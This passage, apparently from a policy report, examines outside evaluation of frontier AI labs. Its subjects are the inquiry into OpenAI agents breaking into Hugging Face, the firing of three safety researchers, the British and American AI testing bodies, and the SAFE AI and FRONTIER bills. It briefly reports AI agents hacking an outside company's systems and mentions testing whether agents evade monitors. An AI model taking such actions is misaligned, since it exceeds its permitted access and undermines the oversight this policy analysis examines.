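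The 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. This is believable, since OpenAI had adopted the investigators' method of checking the data. The inquiry is harder to connect with OpenAI's measures to prevent another break-in, because the company had announced the first of them before the inquiry began and kept its remedies out of the investigators' scope.

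### The October dismissals

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also helped investigate the attack.

OpenAI said an internal investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, added that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in public. The company told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns.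 It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

Korbak said OpenAI told him only verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and did not tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

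Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three fired researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

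Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports the letter's claim that she opened a sensitive message by accident and then told an executive. According to the letter, the three had also coordinated with board members and senior executives on their contacts with outsiders.

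Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't properly release, but it hasn't said publicly what any of the researchers did. The researchers have an obvious interest in their own version, though they have made specific claims that OpenAI could contradict. METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but declined to comment on the dismissals.

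The effect on other employees may not depend much on who is right. An engineer who hears that a colleague lost his job over how he communicated with METR, but doesn't know which message was unacceptable, can be safe only by telling METR less. The letter claimed that colleagues had already become "afraid to speak", but that was the impression of three people who had just left, and nobody has independently measured how common the fear is.

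The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed asked it to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* calls those rules a key early test of whether the company wants open discussion. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research makes the rules clear for employees on the approved list and gives everyone else another reason to stay quiet. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse not to bring in outside assessors, but it did bring them in, including METR.

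Future evaluators could provide better evidence about candour by publishing how many employees they asked to interview and how many declined. The nine researchers who spoke to METR's team in the summer would be a rough baseline.

### Repairs and release decisions

Most of the documented changes are ones that a single team could make quickly, such as improving a test, correcting a report or closing a security hole. There is no public evidence in any of these cases that a developer cancelled or delayed a training run or a release because of an outside finding. Anthropic's proposed steps to reduce pressure on its models' reasoning come closest, since they affect how it trains future models, though not whether it trains them.

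The LessWrong discussion also mentions a temporary slowdown that OpenAI announced in August. METR's findings may have contributed to it, but so may public alarm and OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators' report can't show which of these mattered, because the inquiry's terms excluded remedies.

Developers rarely asked outsiders whether to release a model. METR's review of gpt-oss did not cover whether OpenAI should release it, just as Bomber Command's analysts did not study which targets to bomb. The reviews that came closest to that question were reassuring. METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 was low, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold. A company that goes ahead after a favourable review has not ignored advice. Developers would face a harder test if an evaluator told them, shortly before a valuable release, that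 the model was too dangerous.

Britain's institute may already have given such a warning in private. It was testing OpenAI's safeguards in the months before the company released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and its reports could have delayed either product without OpenAI announcing it. If OpenAI ignored a warning, confidentiality agreements would make that just as hard to detect.

To make this influence easier to see, METR suggested that developers publish the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, or at least share them with outside reviewers before testing begins. If a model then crossed a threshold and its developer released it anyway, the reviewers would know that the developer had overridden its own rule, and could tell the public if their contract allowed it.

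## Placing technical advisers inside government bodies

Outside reviewers who think a developer is about to release a dangerous model can warn the company and perhaps the public. A government can also pass a law that stops the release. But officials need people who can judge the technical evidence, and in early 2023 governments employed very few of them.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Hogarth said that when he arrived that June, the ministry responsible had one full-time researcher on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

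Hogarth recruited from universities and AI companies. Early recruits included Yarin Gal from Oxford and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving later joined from Google DeepMind. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its researchers work in the same ministry as the officials who write AI policy. In 2025 Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. This gave her the kind of access to the Prime Minister that the heads of the RAF's operational research sections had to their commanders.

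The institute advises ministers but does not regulate companies, which let it test their models by agreement. The clearest public evidence of its influence is that OpenAI strengthened safeguards after the institute's tests. Its effect on British law is harder to see. In July 2024 the government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Ministers may have had other reasons to wait, such as fear of driving away investment. Their advice from the institute is mostly private, so outsiders can't tell whether the institute pressed for the bill.

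### An American centre with three names

The United States put its researchers in the Commerce Department. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that develops measurements and technical standards and has little history of regulating companies.

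In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its mandate was to make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for "demonstrable risks" such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and compare American systems with those of rival countries. It would also resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome and serve as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

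Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argued that this moved the centre away from its earlier mission of working with universities and civil society as well as companies. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, thought that a body with this role, working through voluntary agreements, could not be independent of the industry. Both criticisms describe the mandate fairly, but the centre still did useful work under its new name. Its testers found the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent the following month.

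The centre's position became much less secure in 2026. In April a former Anthropic researcher took over as director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. In May the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company, and the White House told it to take the announcement down.

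In June Trump signed an executive order on testing models before release. Administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. The centre continued to test models and work with other agencies. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's power, which suggests that at least one developer preferred the centre to the security agencies that might replace it.

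### Reporting to the White House

By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

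In November, two former government officials gave a similar account in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. They said the centre still belonged to the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office as well, under an informal arrangement. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working there.

Critics worried that the administration might politicise decisions about dangers such as biological weapons, or that the centre might change or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force led by the Director of National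 Intelligence, and had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers.

Nobody quoted in the story describes officials changing a finding, so the fear of altered results is unconfirmed. It is better documented that the centre stopped publishing. Officials ordered it to stop in June, members of Congress were asking about the order in August, and the centre was still not publishing in November. Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the order, and according to The Information he was already helping to manage the centre. The centre's closeness to the White House therefore seems to have harmed its advice to the public.

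Having three of the centre's officials work close to White House staff may have improved its advice to the President. In June a White House national security memo discussed AI threats without mentioning the centre, which would be harder to overlook with its officials nearby. Their findings could also matter more than before, because the administration now reviews frontier models before release. Secrecy did less harm to the wartime sections, because a commander could see from the next month's patrols whether their advice had worked. If the centre wrongly tells the White House that a model is safe, the first evidence of the mistake may be an accident, and no outside researcher will have had the chance to check the test.

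The informality makes matters worse. Harold Larnder's rules at Coastal Command at least made clear who decided where a report went. When staff answer to one department on paper and to another office in practice, an analyst may not know whose permission a report needs, and nobody has to take responsibility for suppressing it. The centre also lacks a permanent director, which adds to the problem. The official who replaced the ousted director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since.

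Money limits the centre too. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its entire annual budget would pay for the computing in about 25 inquiries like the one into the Hugging Face break-in, with nothing left for salaries. METR secured funding commitments of about seven times that budget in six months.

Higher pay elsewhere makes it hard for any government to recruit. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The few people who work on AI policy also change jobs often. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's AI safety law from the Carnegie Endowment research institute, records that one contributor has since gone to California's emergency services office, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, but they also mean a government tester may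 be assessing a future employer.

### Advice under contract in Europe

A government that can't hire enough specialists can contract for some of their time. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. METR has a contract to give the Office technical assistance with its methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

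METR's contract to advise the Office resembles the US Navy's wartime contract with Columbia University. The Office gets advice from people who have tested models inside several companies, experience its own staff could take years to gain. METR's staff can give that advice without worrying about promotion in Brussels. The contract provides only a small part of METR's income, so METR could say publicly that the Office had ignored its advice, unless the contract limited what it could disclose.

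An outside contractor is also further from the decision. METR can explain how to test whether an AI agent would evade its monitors, but it won't usually be present when officials decide whether a company's answer is good enough. It also has a conflict of interest, because it needs the goodwill of Anthropic and OpenAI to work inside them, and both might object to a test that METR had helped a regulator design. The Office could reduce this risk by asking other specialists to criticise METR's proposals. METR has not described what the Office did with its advice, so the contract is better evidence of how a regulator can obtain expertise than of whether the expertise changed anything.

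### The SAFE AI Act

Neither the British institute nor the American centre can compel a company to let it in. Two proposals in the US Congress would require the largest developers to undergo outside examination, but they differ on who would conduct it.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

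The draft would also let the Commerce Department's centre limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight, so the centre could in effect ban AI research that runs without people. Wartime analysts had no comparable power, and even the resident inspectors at nuclear plants can't decide how fast the industry may develop new reactors.

Jacobs argues for the bill on the grounds that "no industry gets to police itself", according to the Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, the only Republican of the three, wants companies to show due diligence before a system goes into wide use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the more practical argument that, with only about five frontier developers, a government team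 could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch.

The institute adds that any such requirement would work only as well as the centre can keep up with every release. With $10 million a year, the centre has little capacity to do so. The bill's timetable is another weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, evaluators might not begin work until September 2028.

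### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a much longer draft they had published in June. That draft would also have established the centre in law and given it $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed the centre's director, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but the White House could still pressure a director chosen by the Secretary.

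*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes the July bill. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and have an independent auditor check every year that they followed it. Very large developers would also have to hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess them continuously. The verifier would judge whether the plan was good enough, including for models used only internally. If a company faithfully followed a bad plan, the verifier would have a problem to report even though the auditor would not.

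A developer would count as very large only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A new company that had spent $15 billion but had little revenue would be exempt from continuous assessment, even if it had trained the most dangerous model in the country.

Supporters of private verifiers argue that the government can't simply run the tests itself, because good tests don't exist yet. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes this case and concludes that the science has to develop quickly. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, expects competition to improve verifiers' methods faster than a law could, and wants the government to revoke the licences of verifiers whose work fails in practice.

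Competition would help only if developers preferred strict verifiers to lenient ones, and a developer that pays for its own assessment often has reason to prefer a lenient one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two new state laws on AI auditors, raised this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The threat of losing a licence would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but officials might discover that a verifier had been too lenient only after something went wrong. To catch the problem earlier, the July bill would have Congress's auditors review each year whether the verifiers are independent and whether there are enough of them.

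| | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Government evaluators inside companies | Licensed private verifiers, hired by the largest developers |
| What they judge | Whether models meet government standards | Whether the developer's own plan controls catastrophic risk |
| Whom they answer to | The Commerce Department | The developer that hires them and the department that licenses them |
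| Power to stop a model | The Commerce Secretary can block its release | The government can impose emergency restrictions |
| State laws | States can go further | The July bill overrode some; the revised bill leaves stronger ones in place |
| Status, 4 December 2026 | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor | Introduced in July; since revised by Trahan, without Obernolte's formal support |

### Choosing between them

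A company could not dismiss a government evaluator or choose a more lenient one. But the evaluator's superiors could ignore or suppress a finding, as managers of bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have sometimes done. The centre's experience in 2026 makes this a serious objection to the SAFE AI Act, because the Act's evaluators would answer to the same department as the centre. The White House would have more difficulty silencing a private verifier, but a developer could influence one more easily.

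Either arrangement would work better if its examiners had a right to publish at least a summary of their findings. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could also stay independent of developers if the government assigned them and paid them from a levy on the industry. Congress could then use METR and similar groups without waiting for the centre to hire hundreds of people.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, is more concerned with what happens after an examiner finds a problem. She argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. The SAFE AI Act addresses this better because it combines testing with binding standards and liability. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted the government to be able to make companies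 fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Unpassed bills expire when the present Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) points out. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each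 chamber, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, its sponsors could need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The White House is moving towards private assessment without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The federal government does not yet license such auditors, so for now developers will choose their own.
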